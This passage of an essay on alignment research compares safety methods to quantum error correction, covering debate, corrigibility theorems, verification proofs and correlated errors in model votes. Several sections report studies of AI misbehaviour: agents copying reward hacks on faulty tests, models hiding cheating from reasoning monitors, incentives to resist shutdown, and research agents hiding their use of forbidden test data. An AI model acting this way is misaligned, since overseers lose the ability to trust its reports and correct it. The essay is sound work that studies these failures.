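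An earlier study of the same kind of question found no benefit from debate. Michael and colleagues attributed the difference partly to their own longer debates and to letting judges ask questions. All these tests gave the debaters an advantage by hiding text from the judge, whereas in the case that matters most for alignment, the judge can see everything but does not understand it.

### An agent that accepts shutdown

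An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues proposed five criteria:

- It shuts down when asked.
- It does not try to stop people from asking.
- It does not try to get itself shut down.
- Any other systems it builds also accept shutdown.
- Otherwise it carries out its task as usual.

They also showed why an agent that only maximises a numerical reward tends to resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) generalised that result. Suppose an agent earns up to 1 point per step for its task, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the task is worth at most 10 points. After shutdown, it earns nothing. If the agent can also tamper with its reward so that it gets more than 2 points for every later step, tampering is worth more than 18 points, so the agent prefers it to both the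 task and shutdown. Rewarding the agent for shutdown creates a different problem, because it then has a reason to get itself shut down.

Nayebi's solution gives the agent five separate utilities, each with its own weight:

| Utility | What it rewards or penalises | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for a person's decision, −1 for acting or shutting down without one | 60 |
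| Switch access | A penalty for changing whether the off switch works | 50 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 40 |
| Low impact | A penalty of up to 1 for changing what the agent could achieve later | 30 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −1 and +1 | 1 |

The example weights, which are not Nayebi's, satisfy the theorem's conditions if the smallest impact the agent must avoid carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent loses 2 × 60 = 120 points by acting without permission. It could gain at most 80 points from truthfulness, 30 from low impact and 2 from the task, or 112 in all, so waiting is always better, however useful the task.

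Nayebi proved that, in a single round, every agent that maximises this total waits for a person's decision, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and avoids unnecessary impact. A further theorem covers many rounds and, as the fourth criterion requires, agents that create other agents.

The theorem is a less direct answer to the negative result than it may seem. The weighted total is still a single number, so keeping the utilities separate is not enough to avoid the problem. The agent waits because waiting earns it a large reward. In the single-round game, it can only act, wait or shut down, so the theorem does not cover what it would do if it could tamper with its rewards.

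A corrigible agent can also do harm. If the person in charge approves everything, the agent will wait for permission and then carry out even a disastrous plan. Nayebi proved that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. To guarantee a benefit, he assumed that a vigilant overseer stops the agent whenever the available information suggests its plan is worse than shutdown, and that shutting down does no harm on average. The first assumption could fail, as ordinary human feedback can, because the overseer may not understand the plan.

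In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman (2019) added a safety layer to an agent that maximises any utility function, and proved that the agent has no incentive to resist changes to its goals. The agent also has a reason to protect key parts of the layer. But the proof covers only "non-hostile universes", in which nothing is strong enough to break the layer from outside. How to limit the damage after a successful attack remained an open problem.

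### Proofs about a model of the world

A more ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system's actions are safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe an approach with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification in that model.

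For an AI system that sets a patient's insulin dose, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might be that blood sugar stays above a dangerous level with a probability of at least 99.999% on any day. The verifier would check a proof that the chosen doses achieve this. Patients differ, so the model should allow for every plausible response, including unlikely ones. The guarantee applies if the real patient's response is within that range.

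Such proofs are already feasible at a large scale for software, where the world model is simple. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Earlier projects of this kind took years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). This one took a few weeks because Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs.

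EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs that call functions in those libraries. Each proof shows that the program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all would be impossible. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process.

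All three of Dalrymple's components are present here. The world model is a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the specification is that the program must not crash, and the verifier is the small core of the Rocq proof checker. Nobody has to trust Claude, because Rocq rejects any faulty proof. But the guarantee is narrow, since a program that always gives the wrong answer and then exits normally would pass.

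A stronger specification takes more human work. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, including that past messages stay secret if an attacker later steals a key. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines stating what the software should do and how the processor works. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, and a mistake in them could make a correct proof worthless. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering, and the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing the right specification.

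For an AI system that acts in the open world, the world model is also much harder to get right. Engineers design a processor to follow a written description, but nobody has such a description of a patient, an economy or a person reading an AI system's advice. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model has to include only the effects that matter to the specification, in as much detail as the use requires. That helps with an insulin pump, whose dangers are fairly well known, but less with a general assistant, because deciding which effects matter would require knowing most of the ways the assistant could cause harm.

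A learned model could fill some of the gaps. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings and also build a simpler, symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. They would measure the difference between the two and correct it as they go. But Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that accurate predictions do not make a model safe to rely on. Errors can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way it evaluates plans, and later updates can preserve them.

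### How close these results come to a threshold theorem

The proofs about software most closely resemble the threshold theorems, but they are about ordinary programs, not the behaviour of AI systems.

| | Debate | Nayebi's corrigible agent | Proofs about 123 libraries | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | The answer that careful human review would reach | Five criteria, though others define corrigibility differently | No crashes | Different for each use |
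| Critical value | Alice's average score, if Bob is strong enough | None | Not needed, since a proof either passes or fails | None so far |
| Constructive scheme | Full rules, but the debaters still need training | Explicit utilities, but the agent has to learn them | Finished proofs | A framework |
| Bounded cost | Yes, but the bounds are very large | No bound on the cost of learning the utilities | A few weeks of work | Unknown |
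| Testable assumptions | Some | Some | Yes | Depends on the world model |

The quantum theorem's most important feature was its critical value, because once error rates are below it, engineers can add qubits instead of improving them. Nayebi's theorem has no such value. It limits the chance of a violation to a constant times the error in what the agent has learned, so making that limit ten times lower requires learning ten times more accurately. With the example weights above, the chance of a violation in one round could be as high as 830 times the largest error in any of the five learned utilities. Guaranteeing a chance below one in a thousand would require each utility to be accurate to about one part in a million in every possible situation. Better weights would lower the factor of 830, but not below 160 if the agent has to avoid impacts as small as 0.1.

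Nayebi replies that the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of collecting enough data and generalising from it. His theorem for many rounds also relaxes the requirement by using the average squared error instead of the largest error. But an average has the same weakness as random testing when a system is attacked or given a new job. A further difficulty is that the truthfulness utility depends on the true state of the world, which neither the agent nor the overseer can see directly in Nayebi's model, so someone would need another way to find out which messages are true.

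Prover–estimator debate offers a better candidate for a critical value. An honest Alice with stable arguments can earn an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of levels. If Alice is right only a fraction of the time, a strong Bob can limit her average score to about that fraction of the same value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could therefore tell from her score whether training had worked. But a weak Bob would let a dishonest Alice score just as well, so developers would need separate evidence that Bob is strong enough.

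The theorem proves that a strong enough Bob exists, but not that training will produce one. The proof constructs Bob step by step with an algorithm that would have to know the right answers already, so nobody can run it. Calderbank and Shor's 1995 existence proof for good quantum codes had a similar gap, but the gap mattered less because Shor's and Steane's codes were already available.

The amount of computation needed is also uncertain. Suppose each claim splits into three, there are six levels, and ρ is 2. An honest Alice then scores at least 1/128. To distinguish her from an Alice who is right 90% of the time, Bob has to limit her gains from dishonesty to less than a thousandth of a point. By the theorem's formula, he then needs at most about 90 billion queries to Alice's model for each bit of the question, up to a constant factor. A trained neural network might manage with far less computation.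 Early estimates of the overhead of quantum error correction were also very high and later fell substantially, but engineers could calculate the overhead for a particular machine. Nobody can yet do this for a debate, because nobody knows how stable real arguments are.

Researchers could test several of the assumptions now. They could plant harmful plans in overseers' work and measure how often the overseers stop them. They could also estimate stability by changing individual claims in real arguments and recording how often the conclusion changes. Consistent human error is harder to measure, since the people checking the judges may share their mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list it among the problems their protocol does not solve, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in their choice of claims. They present debate as one part of a larger case for safety that still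 has "a lot more holes to fill".

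## Redundancy among AI systems and the problem of shared errors

Once qubits are good enough, engineers can make a quantum computer more reliable by adding more of them. The nearest equivalent in AI is to ask several copies of a model the same question and take a vote. Voting works very well if the copies make mistakes independently, but much less well if they tend to make the same ones.

### Christiano's reliability amplification

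In October 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who later helped devise debate, was looking for a way to build a capable AI system from many weaker agents, each doing a small part of the work. Combining agents makes failure more common. If ten agents each fail 1% of the time and any failure spoils the result, the combination fails almost 10% of the time. After a few rounds of combining, failure is nearly certain. Christiano therefore wanted a second procedure, reliability amplification, to bring the failure rate back down.

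In his model, each agent is aligned with probability 1 − ε and hostile with probability ε. Three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the one with the most votes wins. The probability that at least two agents are hostile is only about 3ε². The probability that exactly one is hostile is about 3ε, and a random choice would then pick the hostile agent's proposal a third of the time, giving a failure rate of about ε, no better than a single agent's. Voting improves on this only if the two aligned agents recognise good proposals more often than chance.

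If three AI systems always fail independently, each at a rate of ε, a majority vote among them fails at a rate of about 3ε². Suppose that combining ten such groups multiplies the failure rate by ten. A full round of voting and combining then turns ε into 30ε², which has the same form as the Ap² of concatenated quantum codes and gives a threshold of 1/30. An initial failure rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.027% after two, while the system becomes more capable.

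Christiano expected the real gain to be smaller, because aligned agents would sometimes miss a bad proposal. If voting only divides the failure rate by a constant, starting with better agents doesn't guarantee success. The scheme then works only if combining agents adds more capability than restoring reliability removes. He thought this plausible but far from certain.

Ordinary redundancy also relies on each question having one right answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If agents with different good answers can't settle on one, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. In a group of three, a hostile agent much cleverer than the other two might also talk them into a bad choice.

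The scheme also needs failures to be rare on every question. If each agent independently fails 60% of the time on a hard question, a majority of three fails about 65% of the time. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on a task with one right answer at every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had usually managed five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, and almost always failed on longer versions.

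Meyerson and colleagues used separate model calls for each move. Every call received a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the new position. Short inputs contained less that could mislead the model, and short answers were easy to compare.

For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose a call is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

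1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is above one half, a large enough k brings this as close to 1 as anyone wants. If p is below one half, a larger k makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The necessary k grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of calls grows as s ln s. By this formula, a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without an error takes:

| Accuracy of one call | Lead needed (k) | Average calls per move |
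|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or less | No lead is enough | – |

At 99.9% accuracy, a task a million times longer would need a lead of only 5. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call, because two answers agree only if all their moves match.

The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that made roughly one mistake in a thousand moves. With k set to 3, the run took more than three million calls and got every move right.

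But the model's mistakes were not fully independent. The system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), since these often came from confused reasoning. When Meyerson and colleagues counted such answers as votes, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if mistakes were independent. Discarding such answers removed some of these double errors, but one move still took 18 rounds to settle.

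The experiment tested whether a model can carry out a known plan, not whether it can make a good one. Its vote counter was also ordinary software that almost never fails, whereas von Neumann had to allow for faulty voting.

### What a shared error does to a vote

Suppose three copies of a model each give a wrong answer 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, as with the three-bit repetition code.

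Now suppose that 0.2 percentage points of that 1% come from questions that every copy gets wrong, perhaps because the same false claim appeared in their training data. On the other questions, each copy errs independently about 0.8% of the time, which adds about 0.02% to the vote's error rate. The majority is therefore wrong about

0.2% + 0.02% = 0.22%

of the time, seven times as often as with independent mistakes. More copies shrink only the 0.02%, so even a thousand of them could not bring the error rate below 0.2%.

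Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two models that check the same claims. If each accepts a false claim with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

When p is small, the second term is much larger than the first unless ρ is tiny, so shared errors fall in proportion to p instead of p². If ρ stayed at about 0.2, as in the example above, cutting each copy's error rate tenfold would cut shared errors only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for independent copies. Correlated noise weakens a quantum code in the same way.

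### How often models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

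Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern that year using a different measure. If the pattern continues, a second model's opinion will become less independent of the first's as models become more accurate.

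Some wrong answers are tempting to people as well, so agreement above chance doesn't show that models are unusually alike. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, offers a comparison with people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, their votes carry as much information as

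n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. By the same measure, panels of human annotators were worth between four and six votes.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong about 0.02% of the time. Many of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on sentences where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

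Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). No vote among those language models could therefore be right on more than 94.8% of the problems. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%.

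Multiple-choice tests may also hide failures that models share. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in two formats. When the models had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that every model missed. When the questions were multiple choice, at least one model got each question right, probably helped by lucky guesses. These counts are small enough that a few errors in the answer key could change them noticeably.

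### Cheating that spreads between agents

The models in those studies worked separately. AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, which gives them another way to fail together.

Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments, with methods and predictions fixed in advance, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent whose code passed the faulty test had therefore cheated. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six commercial models, with about 80% running on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

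When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which marked code that passed the visible tests as "accepted". Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If three agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, a majority cheats about 1.4% of the time. If each has a 94% chance, a majority cheats about 99% of the time, so a majority vote would be less reliable than a single agent.

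In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

Rejecting a cheat only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

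Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

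Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use.

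Shor's fault-tolerant circuits deal with a similar problem by giving each data qubit its own ancilla, which stops one fault from spreading through a block. The equivalent for AI agents is to collect each agent's answer before it sees the others', as Meyerson and colleagues did. The agents in Christiano's scheme talk first, which could make their errors less independent. But the main reason to use a team is that agents can build on one another's work, and they can't do that if they never see it.

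### Errors that respond to correction

Training an AI model to correct one error can make the next one harder to detect, whereas correcting an error in a quantum computer does not. Training changes the source of the errors by strengthening whatever earns a high score, including undetected bad behaviour, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run put pressure on the model to include less evidence of cheating in its written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.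 If the total number of cheats also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled.

Anyone who measured cheating by reading the reasoning would have concluded that cheating was falling. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

Vaid describes two related results. In 2025, Baker and colleagues made a monitor of a model's reasoning part of its training reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intent to cheat. A 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that penalising only a model's final actions can also lead to concealment, which carries over to new tasks. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may therefore not prevent concealment.

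A vote among models avoids this problem when the models stay fixed. But if developers use the results to train the next model, or keep whichever version passes the most checks, they again favour errors that the checks miss.

### Making errors more independent

Redundancy can still help when systems share errors. An error floor of 0.2% may be acceptable for sorting email, though not for a task with a million steps. The threshold theorems don't require complete independence, only that joint failures become rare fast enough. Engineers can also lower the floor, as Google's did on quantum chips where bursts of errors had set it.

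Using different models is one way to do this for AI. Chen compared repeated answers from the best single model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.80, with answers from six models of similar accuracy, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42. With three answers each, the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. But mixing models of unequal quality reduced accuracy on hard questions. Across 455 groups of three, voting on these questions was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted it. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation among the nine judges would raise their value from 2.2 votes to 3.5.

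Choosing models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors, since Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models using probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity to estimate whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of probe, shared errors rose slightly.

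Their formula shows why the benefit was so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate instead reduces them to 4.2%. Better training can therefore help more than variety while models still make many mistakes, provided it doesn't make their errors more alike. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that it might.

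Developers could also look for shared errors and train models to avoid them. Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some of these errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they ask each model separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. The two claims can't both be true, so if two models accept both, they must share an error. Like a parity check on a quantum code, this test detects a mistake without revealing the correct answer. In the models' written answers, such checks caught 30% to 78% of shared errors.

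The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Models trained on the same mistaken human judgements could agree in this way, and adding more such models would not help. Chen could count the problems that every model got wrong because mathematics problems come with answer keys. There may be no answer key for a question such as whether a long research plan is safe.

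## Theorems and experiments as grounds for trusting alignment research

When there is no known correct answer to check against, people outside the field need some other reason to trust alignment researchers' claims. AI companies mostly offer experiments on their current models. A smaller group of theorists thinks a convincing case also needs proofs, because tests on today's models may reveal little about much more capable ones.

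### The case for theory

In its 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said that experiments on current models might be too weak a basis for safety, and that a full formal proof of safety might be out of reach. The team therefore looks for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some property, such as honesty, given enough data, training time and computing power.

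Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and formerly the institute's chief scientist, gave two examples of misleading tests on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2026. A program that learns the board game Go by playing one weak opponent picks up tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving expects similar trouble when AI systems learn from weaker human graders. His second example was from about 2022, when his team at DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team also taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably, but he doesn't want safety to depend on it.

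Theory lets researchers study systems that don't exist yet. Irving points out that current models can't sustain a debate for more than a few exchanges, so no experiment can show how a long debate between superhuman systems would go. A mathematician can still analyse such a debate on paper.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, rejects a training method if it can see a plausible way the method could eventually fail. This lets it use theory to rule out most methods quickly, without building them. ARC is also trying to predict a neural network's outputs from its internal workings more efficiently than by random sampling, which is a poor way to find very rare failures.

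A proof also has explicit assumptions, so doubters can challenge them specifically. Critics of quantum computing could dispute the assumption that noise is independent because the threshold theorems depended on it. The Alignment Project, a research fund created by UK AISI, asks for similar theorems about debate. They would show how to convert an argument that a few mistakes can overturn into a more stable one, as error correction does for computations.

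### The case for experiment

Irving thinks laboratories trust experiments because experiments have worked in machine learning for decades. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that releasing gradually more capable systems reveals problems early and gives the company "concrete evidence about what works in practice".

Experimenters can also start before anyone agrees on exact definitions. A theorem about reward hacking needs a precise definition of it, and Irving concedes that the field's central concepts still have gaps. Irving was asked whether a dangerous AI would be truly malicious or just playing a role, and replied that nobody had defined the difference well enough to answer. An experimenter can count how often a model cheats on a set of programming problems without resolving such questions.

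Experiments can reveal problems that theorists have missed. Beth Barnes discovered obfuscated arguments by having people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several other flaws in the rules before getting stuck on that one. Once she had found the problem, it was easy to describe mathematically. ARC admits that its own approach may also miss things, such as methods that work because of some useful structure in real models.

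Even a correct theorem would be only part of the case for trusting a system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four claims a developer would have to defend: that training taught the system to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers when played well, that the system will behave similarly once in use, and that being correct most of the time is safe enough. The debate theorems address the second claim. The first could fail if a model avoided trying its best strategies during training, and the fourth could fail if a capable model could choose when to make its rare mistakes. In 2024, UK AISI expected most of the crucial details in such safety cases to rest on scientific debate about experiments.

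### What funders and governments have cited

The Alignment Project funds a great deal of theory, but it explains the urgency of the work by citing "signs from small-scale experiments" that advanced AI could act unpredictably or undermine its intended goals. According to UK AISI, the fund has grown to £27 million and received more than 800 applications for its first round. It chose 60 projects, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), partly to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems.

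In 2026 Irving co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory and related experiments. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. Of the grant, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Resolution had argued that AI systems could now make real progress on theory, but the funder may have had other reasons for the grant. Coefficient Giving also supports a group led by Scott Aaronson, who had debated the quantum sceptics twenty years earlier. His *Theory and AI Alignment* describes a three-year grant to look for ways of applying theoretical computer science to alignment.

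The organisations involved explain these grants by citing failures in experiments, doubts about current methods and the prospect of future theorems, rather than a theorem that has already convinced them alignment is possible. Their endorsements are also not fully independent, because Irving was chief scientist at UK AISI before co-founding Resolution, and members of the institute's alignment team moved to Resolution too.

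Governments have responded to test results, but who presents the results seems to matter. Irving recalls that other governments paid more attention to work by METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that evaluate AI models, when UK AISI presented it alongside its own work.

### Finding out what a model is aiming for

A model that follows its developers' intentions and one that pursues high scores behave identically whenever the scores reward what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

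The method trains two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims. In one test, the first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The second copy's documents swapped those preferences. Both copies then had to choose, in a programming task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise that as a test and choose whatever it thinks the tester wants.

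Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents described a grader that rewards finishing | Documents described a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
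| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They also ran 14 programming tests using harmless preferences, such as which kind of loop to write. On average, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Behaviour changed much less over the run when the documents set users against company leaders and left the grader out, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

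The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the o3 results do not show how a model would behave after safety training. Still, experimenters value this sort of evidence because it turns a vague worry about motives into a number that developers can track. It also supports the theorists' complaint, because a reward-seeking model could pass an alignment test by working out what the test rewards, then behave differently when nobody is grading it.

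### Fixing ten failures that researchers can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. They chose ten failures that already had public tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier work, invented training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

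On each test, the researchers scored a method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. They combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved results on a test the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced the failure in automated conversations designed to provoke it. Methods developed against only one test did not generalise, so variety in the tests was important.

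Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had one attempt and no chance to learn from the results, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised its score. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. Cost may be the more useful comparison. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost roughly $960, excluding chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

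The researchers also found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, and others hid their use of forbidden test data.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can reduce failures that people know how to measure. It is much weaker evidence that AI can reduce failures like reward-seeking, where a model can do well on a test without having the property the test is meant to detect. The hidden test and the automated conversations make that less likely, but a model could also do well on those without having the property.

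### A prediction that experiments could refute

Mathematics can also help without guaranteeing anything. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever earns a high score. The model is meant to show when such training favours reward-seeking over behaviour that scores well without aiming for the reward. It led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

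As a simplified case, suppose a model practises on 10,000 problems. If they come from 10 kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind gets up to 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If they come from 1,000 kinds, it gets about 10. Working out what the grader rewards could help on all 10,000 problems in both cases, so variety favours this strategy by making narrow tricks less rewarding.

In the toy model, enough variety in the training lets reward-seeking win even if it is very unlikely at the start. The variety needed, plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor each time.

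The o3 results fit the theory but don't test it, because they compare a model early and late in one training run. A proper test would train several models with the same computing power on different numbers of tasks, then measure each with Højmark's method. If the models trained on more tasks were no more reward-seeking, that would count against the theory. Outsiders could learn from that result even if they couldn't follow the mathematics.

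### Judging ideas before anyone has tested them

Experiments and proofs take time, so funders often have to choose between proposals that have neither. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models make such choices. Experienced safety researchers scored AI-written proposals for experiments from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

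Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among the preferences that people felt strongly about after discussion. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which brought estimated agreement to 77%. The benchmark therefore leaves out close calls, where a funder most needs help.

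The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, which is only about two standard errors better than guessing because there were so few pairs. It scored 69% on a separate set of 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do well on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

These results may understate what both groups can do. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 seemed to use little computation and no web search. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, since nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. But if experts disagree this often, outsiders have reason to be wary of any one expert's confidence in a research plan.

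### When proofs become cheap

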